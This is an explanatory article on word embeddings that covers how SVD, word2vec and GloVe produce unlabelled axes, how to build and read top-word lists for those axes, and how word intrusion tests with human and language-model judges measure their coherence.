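# Reading Word-Embedding Dimensions from Their Top-Ranked Words, and What Such Lists Can Show

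## What a word embedding is, and why its axes have no labels

A word embedding is a table of numbers that represents the words of a vocabulary. Each word has one row, called its vector. Language-processing programs use the vector instead of the spelling, because spelling doesn't show that *pear* has more to do with *plum* than with *peer*. A program learns the table from a large body of text (a corpus), without a dictionary, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

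The table's columns are identified only by number. Each column is one coordinate position, or axis, of the vectors, and a typical embedding has a few hundred of them. People often guess what an axis stands for by sorting the vocabulary by its values on that axis and reading the words at the top. This guessing is necessary only because of how modern embeddings are produced, as the simplest word vectors have a label on every column.

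### Counting neighbours

Linguists in the 1950s proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, an idea now known as the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who meets it only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, where *spinach* and *chard* also turn up, will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can do a crude version of this by counting. For every occurrence of a word it looks at, say, the four words on either side and adds them to a tally. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

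| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Every column has a label because it counts one known context word. Sorting by the *pie* column puts *cherry* first and *strawberry* second because they appear near *pie* most often.

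To compare two words, one compares their rows. The dot product multiplies the two rows column by column and adds up the results: v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … It is large when both words have large values in the same columns. It also favours frequent words, whose counts are higher everywhere, so the usual measure divides it by the lengths of the two vectors:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Using only the columns *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine of *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and that of *cherry* and *information* is 0.018. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with its own.

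A full count table has a column for each word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most cells are zero because most pairs of words never appear near each other. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) put the share of zeros at 75–95%, depending on the corpus and vocabulary. A vector whose coordinates are mostly zero, like a typical row of this table, is called sparse.

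Raw counts have two defects. One is that *the* and *and* occur next to everything and swamp the comparison. The standard cure replaces each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and its context,

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

which is positive when the two occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Many researchers then set the negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI, or PPMI. The labels survive all this: the *pie* column is still about *pie*, only in different units.

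The other defect is that *car* and *automobile* have separate columns, so a word that often appears near *car* may look unrelated to one that often appears near *automobile*. Merging the columns fixes this but removes their labels.

### Compressing the table

The oldest widely used merging method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which comes from linear algebra. It factors the word-context table M into three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ, and keeps only the d strongest components, with d usually in the hundreds. The result is the closest approximation to M, in squared error, that d components can give. The word vectors are the rows of the matrix W = U_dΣ_d, which has one row per word and d columns.

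W also equals MV_d, so each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and no single old label fits it. The weights can be positive or negative. An axis might be a small multiple of the *pie* column, minus a small multiple of the *parliament* column, plus tens of thousands of other terms. SVD selects these mixtures by how much of the table they reproduce, regardless of whether a person could name them.

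The program word2vec, which a team at Google released in 2013, gets to a similar place without building the count table. Its best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, comes from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. It starts with two matrices of random numbers: W, which holds a vector for each word, and C, which holds a vector for each word in its role as context. The program then moves through the text. Where *jam* stands near *apricot*, it adjusts the two vectors so that their dot product rises. It also draws a few words at random, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, and adjusts the vectors so that their dot products with *apricot* fall. For a word w, a real neighbour c and k random words n₁ … n_k, the quantity that training pushes up is

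log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−n_k · w)

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. At the end most users keep W and throw C away.

This method is closely related to SVD, though it looks very different. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that with enough axes the objective reaches its optimum when w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k for every pair. So word2vec also splits a table of word-context associations into two smaller matrices. With a few hundred axes the fit can only be approximate, and the objective penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on common ones.

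GloVe, the method of Pennington and colleagues, learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur together. For each pair of words, it fits the dot product of one word's vector and the other's context vector, plus a constant for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's count.

Neither objective contains a term for any single axis. Both depend on the vectors only through dot products, which are sums over all the axes, and many different sets of axes produce the same sums. The number of axes is also an engineering decision. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained a model closely related to skip-gram on 783 million words and tested it on analogy questions (*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?). It answered 23.2% correctly with 50 axes, 45.9% with 300 and 50.4% with 600. People settle on 300 because of results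 like these, not because they have counted concepts.

The result is a dense vector, in which nearly every coordinate is non-zero. A 300-axis model with the 692,000-word vocabulary that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues used has a W of about 208 million numbers. Jurafsky and Martin write that dense vectors work better than sparse ones in every language-processing task, though the reasons are only partly understood. A classifier has fewer weights to learn with 300 inputs than with 50,000, and *car* and *automobile* no longer have unrelated columns. Jurafsky and Martin also write that the dimensions of dense vectors lack "a clear interpretation". According to *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), the early models had readable dimensions because each one was a context word, and word2vec and GloVe lost that readability when they condensed the space.

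All the embeddings described so far are static, so a word has one vector wherever it occurs. *Mouse* has a single row for both the rodent and the computer device. Contextual embeddings, such as those from the language model BERT, give a word a new vector in each sentence. Language models like BERT still use a static table, from which they first look up a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. In BERT's base version, that vector has 768 axes.

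### The space and the axis

People who say that an embedding "captures meaning" may mean that words with similar vectors are related, or that the words with high values on a single axis have something in common. Evidence for the first claim, which is about the space as a whole, is often treated as evidence for the second.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, give an example of an embedding that places similar words close together but has an axis with no clear meaning. They counted word contexts in a very large collection of web pages, converted the counts to PPMI and compressed them with SVD. In one of the resulting models, the nearest neighbours of *pear* are *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*. On the axis where *pear* has its largest value, the words at the positive end are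 *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search*, and the words at the negative end are *sound*, *need*, *s*, *species* and *award*.

These results are compatible because a neighbour search compares whole rows, while a top-word list ranks words by a single column. In a model with 300 axes, the dot product used to calculate the cosine of *pear* and *mango* is a sum of 300 products. It can be high because the two words have similar values on nearly every axis, even if no axis relates specifically to fruit. *Government* can have a high value in the column used for the list and differ from *pear* in the other 299. *Pear* itself can be missing from the list, even though the axis is its strongest, because other words have higher values on it.

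Density makes a meaningless axis more likely. In the 300-axis SVD model of Murphy and colleagues, every one of the 35,560 words has a non-zero value on every axis. They also built a sparse model of the same size, with a constraint that forces most values to zero, and there a word has non-zero values on 28.8 axes on average. A dense axis could still be about fruit, though, if its values for nearly all other words were tiny. The *pear* example shows that good neighbours and a meaningless axis can exist in the same embedding, but it is only one word, chosen by researchers who were arguing for a different kind of vector. Measuring how often this happens would require a test over many axes.

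A jumbled list does not show that the embedding is poor. Murphy and colleagues compared several kinds of word vector on human judgements of similarity and category, and their SVD vectors performed best, along with the sparse ones.

Even when we compare words across the whole space, neighbours can be related in different ways. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a context window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* are other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*. With five words on each side, they are other words from the Harry Potter books, namely *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*.

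Some researchers look for meaning in combinations of axes instead. They train a regression model to predict properties that people attach to a word, such as "is a bird", from all of its coordinates. Accurate predictions don't show that any single axis carries the property, and they may not even show that the embedding as a whole does. Herasimchyk and colleagues trained such models on BERT's input vectors and found that the models could also predict random, meaningless properties to some degree. They concluded that the method mostly measures which words lie close together.

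### What names would be good for

Most uses of an embedding don't require named axes. Search, for instance, needs only the cosines between vectors. People want the axes named when they have to explain something.

A linear classifier that sorts customer messages into complaints and other mail multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight and adds up the results. If the coordinates are word counts, a large weight belongs to a word, perhaps *refund*, and needs no further explanation. If the input is a dense vector, the large weight might belong to axis 112, and a reader still has to work out what that axis represents. *LDIR* (2025), which proposes a more readable kind of text embedding, describes a trade-off in which plain word counts are highly interpretable but perform poorly, while strong neural embeddings perform well but are hard to interpret.

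Researchers still use top-word lists to help explain dimensions in current models. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), researchers looked for the dimensions that matter most to an embedding model on a given task. They found that one case of translation from Finnish and one of question answering in Japanese each relied on only one or two dimensions. To interpret the important dimensions, they changed to new axes using a statistical method called independent component analysis, then listed the words with the highest and lowest values. The lists made sense on some datasets, but on others the words formed no clear category. The researchers concede that the quality of the explanations depends heavily on the model and the data.

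Another reason to name the axes is that embeddings absorb stereotypes from the text they are trained on. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), as Jurafsky and Martin recount, found that the occupation closest to *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman* in a word2vec model was *homemaker*. An auditor who knew which axes carried gender could check whether a hiring program gave them weight. The hope that transparency will help expose bias also motivates *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025), a mathematical treatment of word2vec and GloVe. Names are more a convenience than a necessity here, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found their example by vector arithmetic, without interpreting any axis.

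Finally, historians of language train a separate embedding on the texts of each decade to track changes in meaning, such as *broadcast* going from sowing seed to transmitting signals, or *awful* from "full of awe" to "terrible". A word's neighbours show that its meaning has changed, but a named axis could show in what respect. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) addresses this problem, and criticises existing ways of giving each dimension a role because the role is often unclear or too coarse. It uses a set of 65 features that Binder and colleagues had already named in 2016. People had to rate words on every feature by hand, and the original ratings cover 535 words, whereas sorting words by their values on an embedding dimension takes a second and works for the whole vocabulary.

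## How to make and read a top-word list

Most of the work of making a top-word list lies in the decisions around the sort, and two people who decide differently can get different lists from the same axis. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the vocabulary.
2. Decide whether to rescale the vectors.
3. Choose the axes to inspect.
4. Sort the words by their values on each axis.
5. Take k words from each pole, meaning the positive and the negative end.
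6. Propose a label.
7. Write down what would refute the label.

### A six-word example

An invented embedding with six words and two axes is enough to show how several of these steps interact.

| | axis 1 | axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| wolf | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| lion | 0.9 | 0 |
| bread | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| cheese | 0 | 0.9 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0 |
| iron | 0 | −1.0 |

Sorting by axis 1 gives *wolf*, *lion*, *bread*, then *cheese* and *iron* tied at 0, then *truck*. With k = 2, the list for the positive pole is *wolf* and *lion*, and "animals" is a fair guess. With k = 3, the list also includes *bread*, whose value is only 0.1, because some word has to come third. Printing the values beside the words makes this weak score easy to see. *Truck* is the only word far out at the negative pole, so a label like "animals versus vehicles" would have only one word to support "vehicles".

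The two poles are best listed separately, because sorting by absolute value mixes them. On axis 1, such a sort puts *wolf* and *truck* in joint first place and *lion* third, so the list looks like a jumble even though the positive pole is easy to read on its own.

The table can answer two questions that people often run together: which words are extreme on this axis, and which axis is strongest for this word? Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, give the two answers different names. The *extreme-words* of an axis are the k words with the highest values on it or, for the negative pole, the k words with the lowest. If V is the vocabulary and r(w)_c is the value of word w on axis c, then

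E(c, +, k) = { w ∈ V : at most k words x ∈ V have r(x)_c ≥ r(w)_c }

and E(c, −, k) has ≤ in place of ≥. To find *strong-words*, one reads along each word's row instead of down a column:

SC(w) = (a, sign of r(w)_a), where a is the axis with the largest |r(w)_a|

S(c, ±) = { w ∈ V : SC(w) = (c, ±) }

Using absolute values causes no problem here, because the definition still uses the sign to assign each word to a pole. In the example, S(1, +) contains *wolf* and *lion*, S(1, −) contains *truck*, S(2, +) contains *bread* and *cheese*, and S(2, −) contains *iron*.

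Every axis has extreme-words, whether or not it means anything, because some words must have the highest values. Each word is a strong-word of only one axis, so one axis may have thousands of strong-words and another almost none. A word can be an extreme-word of an axis without being a strong-word of it, or the reverse. *Bread* is in E(1, +, 3), but its strongest axis is axis 2. In the SVD model of Murphy and colleagues, *pear* was missing from the list for its strongest axis.

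The definition of extreme-words also leaves out words that tie at the cut-off. *Cheese* and *iron* tie for fourth place on axis 1, so with k = 4 both are left out and the set has three members. This matters for sparse vectors, where most of the vocabulary ties at exactly zero.

Some studies first find the axis where a given word has its highest value, then list the top words on that axis. *SCDTour* (2025) does this with the top five words to track changes in word meaning between two periods. In its 200-axis embedding, the top words on the axis for *graft* in the earlier period are *flowering*, *pear*, *pendulous*, *deciduous* and *sycamore*. In the later period, *graft* has its highest value on a different axis, where the top words are *respiratory*, *intestinal*, *pulmonary*, *uterine* and *inflammation*. The lists clearly show the change from gardening to surgery, although *graft* itself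 is on neither.

### What rescaling does

Suppose we multiply every value on axis 2 by 20. The order of the words on the axis stays the same, so its extreme-words do too. But *wolf* is now (1.0, 2.0), so axis 2 becomes its strongest axis and the word joins *bread* and *cheese* among the strong-words there, even though only the unit of measurement has changed. Any claim about a word's strongest axis therefore requires a common unit across axes, such as the standard deviation of each column. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) replace the original axes with new ones and often supply this unit as part of the calculation. PCA orders its new axes by how much the words vary along them, and ICA looks for axes whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve.

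Subtracting a constant from a column works in much the same way. It keeps the order of words on that axis but can change which axis is strongest for a word. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the word vectors in an embedding share a large common vector, which is their average. In the published word2vec vectors, this common vector has a length of 0.69, and the word vectors have an average length of 2.04. If the common vector has a large coordinate on an axis, that axis can be the strongest for many words that have nothing particular in common, which is a reason to subtract that coordinate from the column.

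Dividing each row by its length does change the order. *Wolf* becomes (0.995, 0.0995) and *lion* becomes (1, 0), so *lion* overtakes *wolf* on axis 1. *Cheese* overtakes *bread* on axis 2 for the same reason. A word's value on an axis is now the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis. This scaling removes the advantage that long vectors have in the raw list and favours words with small values on the other axes.

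Both rankings are legitimate. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, scaled the vectors of several Russian models to unit length before computing new axes from them. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, computed the new axes first and then scaled the rows. The order affects the scores. If we multiply axis 2 by 20 and then scale the rows, *wolf* drops to 0.45 on axis 1 while *lion* stays at 1. Anyone who publishes a list should say which operations they applied, and in what order.

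### Which words and which axes

A list can contain only words from the embedding's vocabulary, and published embeddings have very large vocabularies. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (Andrews, 2015) lists the top words on the seven GloVe axes where *motorbike* scores highest, using a vocabulary of 131,072 words. One list includes *subjunctive*, *purley*, *11-july*, *broaddus*, *muharram* and *ebit*. Only the list about propellers has a clear theme.

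Rare words would dominate such lists even if frequency had no influence on the values. In a vocabulary of 400,000 words, 390,000 fall outside the 10,000 most common, so by chance alone they would take 39 of every 40 places. Rare words also have noisier values, because a program has few contexts from which to learn their vectors.

The usual remedy is to keep only the most common words. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* uses the 10,000 most common words of each language. *Word Equations* (2020) starts from the 20,000 most common and drops single-letter words and words containing capitals or anything other than unaccented letters. Contextual models need an extra step because they have no single vector for a word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, ran up to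 1,000 sentences per word through each contextual model and averaged the results.

A strict word-frequency cut-off can also mislead. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) gives the top five words for all 300 axes of an ICA-transformed GloVe model with 400,000 words. One list is *family*, *lythraceae*, *chrysobalanaceae*, *polyporaceae* and *pyronemataceae*. The last four are families of plants and fungi. A vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words would almost certainly include *family* but not the other four, so a reader might take the axis to be about relatives. It is worth making the list with both a small and a large vocabulary.

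The timing of the filter also matters, because removing words before computing new axes changes the axes, while removing them afterward only hides some rows. In two of the Russian models that Zobnin examined, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words filled one pole of the first principal component. A third family of models lacked these words because its makers had filtered them out before training.

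The choice of axes determines what the lists are evidence for. The main options are these:

- **At random.** *SPINE* (2017) samples 300 of its 1,000 axes. A random sample is the only selection that supports a statement about the typical axis, short of listing them all.
- **By variance.** Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, took the axes whose values vary most across the vocabulary. These may be unlike the rest. The ranking also depends on the units of each column, and it disappears if one has already set every variance to 1.
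- **By a word.** Andrews and *SCDTour* both chose axes on which a given word scores highest. The lists then tell us about that word's position, not about the embedding in general.
- **By eye.** Someone who looks through 300 lists and publishes the best five has shown that five readable lists exist.

### Sorting and cutting

There is no standard value of k. In *Axis Tour* alone, Yamagiwa and colleagues used five words for printed tables, ten when they asked language models to judge whether neighbouring axes were related, and 100 to compute an average vector for each axis. A list of five fits in a table, but it is easy to find a theme for so few words, and one odd word can strongly affect the interpretation. A list of fifty shows how far down the theme continues, but includes words whose values may be close to those of most words.

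Zobnin read 15 or 30 words from each pole and grouped the longer lists to keep them manageable. The program goes through the selected words from the most common to the least common. It adds each word to an existing group if the two are close enough, for instance with a cosine above 0.6, and otherwise starts a new group. An axis is easier to read if its 30 words fall into two groups rather than twelve. Because the grouping uses the whole vectors, it shows whether the words are close together in the space, but not what property they share.

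The choice of which end of an axis is positive is usually arbitrary, because reversing all the signs on a PCA or ICA axis gives an equally good solution. Programs therefore follow conventions. *Axis Tour* flips each axis so that its skewness is positive, which puts the longer tail of values at the positive end. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the direction that agrees with human ratings of the words.

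Whether reading one pole is enough depends on the axis. Musil and Mareček applied ICA to a 512-axis word2vec model and found that most words sit near zero on an axis, while a smaller group lies far from zero on one side. They counted an axis as one-sided if more than 70% of its strong words were on the same side, and about 361 axes qualified. They hypothesize that these are the interpretable axes and that the others contain mostly noise. The far pole of a one-sided axis may be uninformative, but one has to look at both poles to find out that the axis is one-sided. PCA axes also often have a readable group at each end.

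The first five steps fit into a short script:

```
given:  words   all words, commonest in the training text first
        W       their vectors: one row per word, one column per axis
        n = 20000,  k = 15

# 1. vocabulary
keep the first n words
drop words with capitals, digits or symbols, and one-letter words

# 2. scaling (both lines optional; report what you did)
subtract from each column its mean
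divide each row by its length

# 3. axes
axes = 20 column numbers drawn at random; record the random seed

# 4 and 5. sort, then cut at both poles
for each axis a in axes:
    order = kept words sorted by W[word, a], highest first
    print a, "positive pole:", first k words of order
    print a, "negative pole:", last k words of order, lowest first
    beside each word, print its value and its frequency rank

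# the other question: which axis is strongest for a word?
Z = W with each column divided by its standard deviation
for each word w of interest:
    s = the axis a with the largest |Z[w, a]|
    print w, s, sign of Z[w, s]
```

### When frequency fills the list

The script prints frequency ranks because an axis can reflect how common words are instead of what they mean. Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their values on the first two principal components and found that both vary with word frequency. Anyone who starts by reading the first principal component is likely to see this effect.

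Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, a study from October 2026, give a clear demonstration with four books. Their aim was to find out whether a text returns to its themes in clusters, and for that they needed axes that stood for themes. They replaced each word of a book with its 300-axis GloVe vector and ran PCA on the resulting sequence, so a word that occurs 200 times counts 200 times. Because they knew that frequency would interfere, they first removed the 100 commonest words of each book, along with words that occur fewer than five times. Here are the first four words at each pole of the first component, with the number of times each occurs in the book:

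| | positive pole | negative pole |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | gerasim (26), maidservant (5), irritably (6), piteously (7) | any (466), government (64), than (533), its (568) |
| *On the Origin of Species* | sessile (11), faunas (14), ovules (6), plumage (9) | he (163), him (17), said (47), us (104) |
| *Great Expectations* | jaggers (242), townsman (6), biddy (231), peeped (5) | will (174), government (5), its (151), year (26) |
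| *Ulysses* | wonderworker (6), dedalus (174), maggy (9), purefoy (20) | government (14), any (191), than (169), people (78) |

In all four books the component contrasts rare words with common, general ones. In the three novels many of the rare words are characters' names, and in Darwin they are technical terms. Because the same kind of contrast appears in novels with no biology in them, "biology versus people" is unlikely to explain the axis, though it fits the *Origin of Species* words and a reader who had only that list might well choose it as a label. Degli Esposti and Montemurro treat the component as an artefact of the GloVe space.

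The frequency ranks beside a list should come from the text on which the embedding was trained or, failing that, from a general frequency list for the language. In *Great Expectations*, *Jaggers* occurs 242 times and *government* only five times, yet *jaggers* is at the pole of rare words. This is because the GloVe vectors were trained on Wikipedia and news text, where *government* is common and *jaggers* is rare. A filter based on counts in the novel would not identify *jaggers* as a rare word.

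Choosing axes by variance makes the problem worse, because the frequency component comes first. In *War and Peace*, it accounts for 7.0% of the variance. The second component accounts for 4.2% but is far more informative about the novel, with *regiment*, *infantry*, *cavalry* and *battalion* at one pole and *really*, *yourself*, *feel* and *myself* at the other.

A quick check is to compute the rank correlation between the words' values on an axis and their frequency ranks. If the correlation is strong, frequency is another possible explanation for any theme the list suggests. The axis may still reflect more than frequency. Technical words are rare, for example, so an axis that separates them from other words would also correlate with frequency.

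### From a list to a label

The quickest way to label an axis is to use its top word. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this in their ICA study, where *[dishes]* labels an axis with *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles* near the top, and *[cars]* labels one with *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*. This method leaves no room for wishful interpretation, but it would have labeled the axis of plant and fungus families *[family]*, which readers could take to mean relatives.

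Researchers increasingly use language models to interpret these lists. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback on Reddit, used whole posts instead of words. Its prompt contains the 30 highest and 30 lowest posts on a principal component, with instructions to give three interpretations ranked by plausibility. Each needs a name of at most five words, an explanation of at most two sentences, and at least one snippet from either end as evidence. Human readers could use the same format, because having to give several interpretations makes it harder to stop at the first theme that comes to mind. Zhang and colleagues gave top-ranked words to several models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined their answers. Agreement between models shows that a label is a natural reading of the list, but it isn't evidence that the label fits words further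 down, which none of the models saw.

A label can be tested when it predicts something about words the labeller hasn't seen. Musil and Mareček describe an ICA axis whose top words are the surnames of famous people called David. The label "surnames" fits that list, but it also predicts that the surnames of famous Peters and Annas will rank high. If they don't, the label is too broad. An easy test is to choose the label from words 1 to 10, write down which words should and should not come next, and only then look at words 11 to 30. Formal scoring with judges, the subject of the next section, measures whether a list is coherent, not whether a particular label is right.

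Other refutations need a comparison list. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) looks for axes that predict a chosen outcome and uses the top 20 words on one axis to describe it as a contrast between technical and sacred language. Three checks support the description: the theme changes when the outcome changes, disappears when random vectors replace the embedding, and is absent from ordinary principal components. If random vectors had produced the same theme, it could not have come from the embedding. The paper states that it did not measure the contrast against an independent classification of registers.

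The paper compares two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two 20-word lists with 10 words in common score 10/30, or about 0.33. According to the paper, two axes in a 300-axis space can be at a modest angle and still share no top words.

This sensitivity is also a reason to remake a list after a small change in the data. Degli Esposti and Montemurro prepared the text of *On the Origin of Species* in two ways that differed in about 1% of the words. The first three components hardly moved, but the sixth turned by 8.5 degrees, which moved a group of words about climate and ice ages across the cutoff for the top 5% of values. Someone who labelled that component "climate" from one version might not have found the theme in the other.

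## How to test whether a list is coherent

People easily find themes even in words drawn at random, so seeing a theme in a top-word list is only weak evidence that the list has one. The word intrusion test instead asks a question with a right answer. An experimenter adds an intruder, a word from outside the list, to an axis's top words, shuffles them and asks a judge to pick it out. Judges can do this reliably only if the other words have something in common that the intruder lacks.

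### Building the questions

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which describe a collection of documents as a mixture of topics. Each topic assigns every word a probability, and people read a topic by its most probable words, much as they read an axis by its top words. Each question in the study listed a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, which people had to identify. Most people immediately pick *apple* from *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow*, but they have to guess when the words are *car*, *teacher*, *platypus*, *agile*, *blue* and *Zaire*.

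Researchers had usually compared topic models by how well the models predicted unseen text. Chang and colleagues found that the model that generally predicted best had the topics that made the least sense to people. Murphy and colleagues, among others, later used Chang's test on word vectors.

To test an axis, the experimenter takes four or five top words from one pole and adds an intruder. The intruder usually has to meet two conditions. As Yamagiwa and colleagues define them, it must rank in the lower half of the vocabulary on the axis under test and in the top 10% on some other axis. The first condition keeps out words that share the theme. If the top words are animals and the intruder is *goat*, judges will fail to spot it even though the axis is clear. The second should keep out words so obscure that a judge could reject them without understanding the other words.

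In a dense embedding, however, nearly every word meets the second condition, including the rare names that make up much of a large vocabulary. A word has a 10% chance of ranking in the top 10% on any one axis. If the other 299 axes of a 300-axis model were independent, the chance that it misses the top 10% on all of them would be 0.9²⁹⁹, or about 2 in 100 trillion. Some experimenters pick one other axis first and draw from its top 10%, but in a vocabulary of 400,000 that still leaves 40,000 words.

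A better safeguard is to use an intruder that is about as common as the top words, as Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) did in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, which tested topic models of philosophy-of-science articles. Otherwise judges can spot the intruder by its frequency alone. In the *War and Peace* example, a judge could pick out *government* from *gerasim*, *maidservant*, *irritably* and *piteously* just because it is the only everyday news word.

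Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early versions of their test required too much general knowledge. They also told judges to focus on meaning and ignore grammar and spelling. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues added easy control questions to catch inattentive judges. They found that judges did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the top words (r = −0.145), so a method that happens to draw distant intruders will look a little better than it is. Correcting for this did not change their ranking of the methods.

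### What guessing would score

With m words to choose from, a judge who guesses is right with probability 1/m, which is 20% for five words and about 17% for six. Over n independent questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is

√[ (1/m)(1 − 1/m) / n ]

Here is what this means for five-word questions:

| Questions | Standard error | Two standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 38% |
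| 100 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 25% |
| 1,024 | 1.25 points | 22.5% |

Someone who tests 20 axes and scores 35% therefore can't rule out luck.

The score is also not the share of readable axes. Suppose that a share p of the axes are so clear that judges always find the intruder, and that judges guess on the rest. With five choices the expected score is

s = p + 0.2(1 − p)

and solving for p gives p = (s − 0.2) / 0.8. A score of 60% then means that half the axes are clear, and a score of 30% means that only one in eight is.

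This estimate can be too low, because judges do worse than chance on some lists. One topic in the study by Chang and colleagues had the words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Of the people who saw it, 87.5% chose *taxis*, one of the topic's own words. The topic therefore scores below chance, even though four of its five words have an obvious theme.

One question is weak evidence about a single axis, because a judge who guesses will find the intruder one time in five. Three guessing judges will all find it one time in 125, so among 300 meaningless axes, two or three would still pass. New questions with other top words and other intruders are more informative than more judges on the same question, because all the judges would see the same intruder, which may happen to be easy or hard to spot.

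Some experimenters let judges express doubt, which makes the chance level harder to state. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, showed students three top words and an intruder from a model of French news text. The students named the right intruder in 35% of tasks. In another 25% they hesitated between two words, one of which was the intruder, and in 2% they found all four words consistent. The study compares the total, 62%, with the 26% that the makers of SPINE reported for word2vec. That comparison is too generous, because a random pair of the four words includes the intruder half the time, and a judge who finds all four consistent has missed it. The students' accuracy when they committed to one word is more telling. They were right about three times in four, against a chance level of one in four.

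### Raw axes against ICA axes

The experiment by Musil and Mareček is a good one to study in detail, because people and language models judged the same kinds of axes. Their word2vec model, trained mostly on news, has 512 axes, and so does its ICA version. They tested both poles of every axis, which makes 1,024 questions for each set. Each question for people had the four most extreme words at one pole and an intruder from the top 10% at a randomly chosen pole of another axis. The table shows how many intruders each judge found:

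| Judge | Raw word2vec axes | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317.3 (31%) | not tested | 425.6 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 291.5 (28%) | 273.7 (27%) | 467.1 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

The human scores differ by about 11 points, or roughly five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. By the formula above, an estimated 14% of the raw poles and 27% of the ICA poles are clear, so ICA about doubles the number of clear poles. This is easy to miss when comparing the unconverted scores of 31% and 42%.

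Musil and Mareček expect most axes to be readable at only one pole, so they put the maximum score at about 50%. But judges would also guess right on a fifth of the questions about unreadable poles, which raises the maximum to 60%. If no axis has two clear poles, about 54% of the ICA axes and 27% of the raw ones have a readable pole. This narrowly supports their statement that most ICA components are interpretable.

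The three judges also agreed more often than they would have by guessing. On the ICA axes, all three found the intruder in 190 questions and all three chose the same wrong word in 82. On the raw axes, those numbers were 90 and 120. Guessing would produce about 8 unanimous right answers and 33 unanimous wrong ones. (Musil and Mareček give 8 for both, but 8 is the expected number for one particular wrong word, and each question has four.) So on many raw axes the judges saw a pattern, but the word that didn't fit it was one of the axis's own top words.

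### Whether the 20% baseline holds for the GPT scores

Musil and Mareček tested the language models differently. For each question, they drew four words at random from the 20 most extreme. They made five sets of these questions for GPT-3.5, and the number of intruders it identified had a standard deviation across sets of about 12 for the raw axes and 6 for the ICA axes. They tested GPT-4 on fewer examples.

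They noticed that GPT-3.5 chose words in some positions more often than in others. To correct for this, they asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in each position. They counted the intruder as found if at least three of the five answers were right.

This rule changes the chance level. If a model guesses afresh each time, the probability of three or more right answers out of five is

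10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

which comes to 59 questions out of 1,024, compared with about 205 for a single guess. A model that always chooses the same position gets exactly one answer in five right, so it never passes. A model that settles on one word for no good reason and repeats it whatever the order passes 20% of the time. It can't get any higher without real knowledge, because only one of the five words can receive three or more votes, and that word is the intruder at most one time in five.

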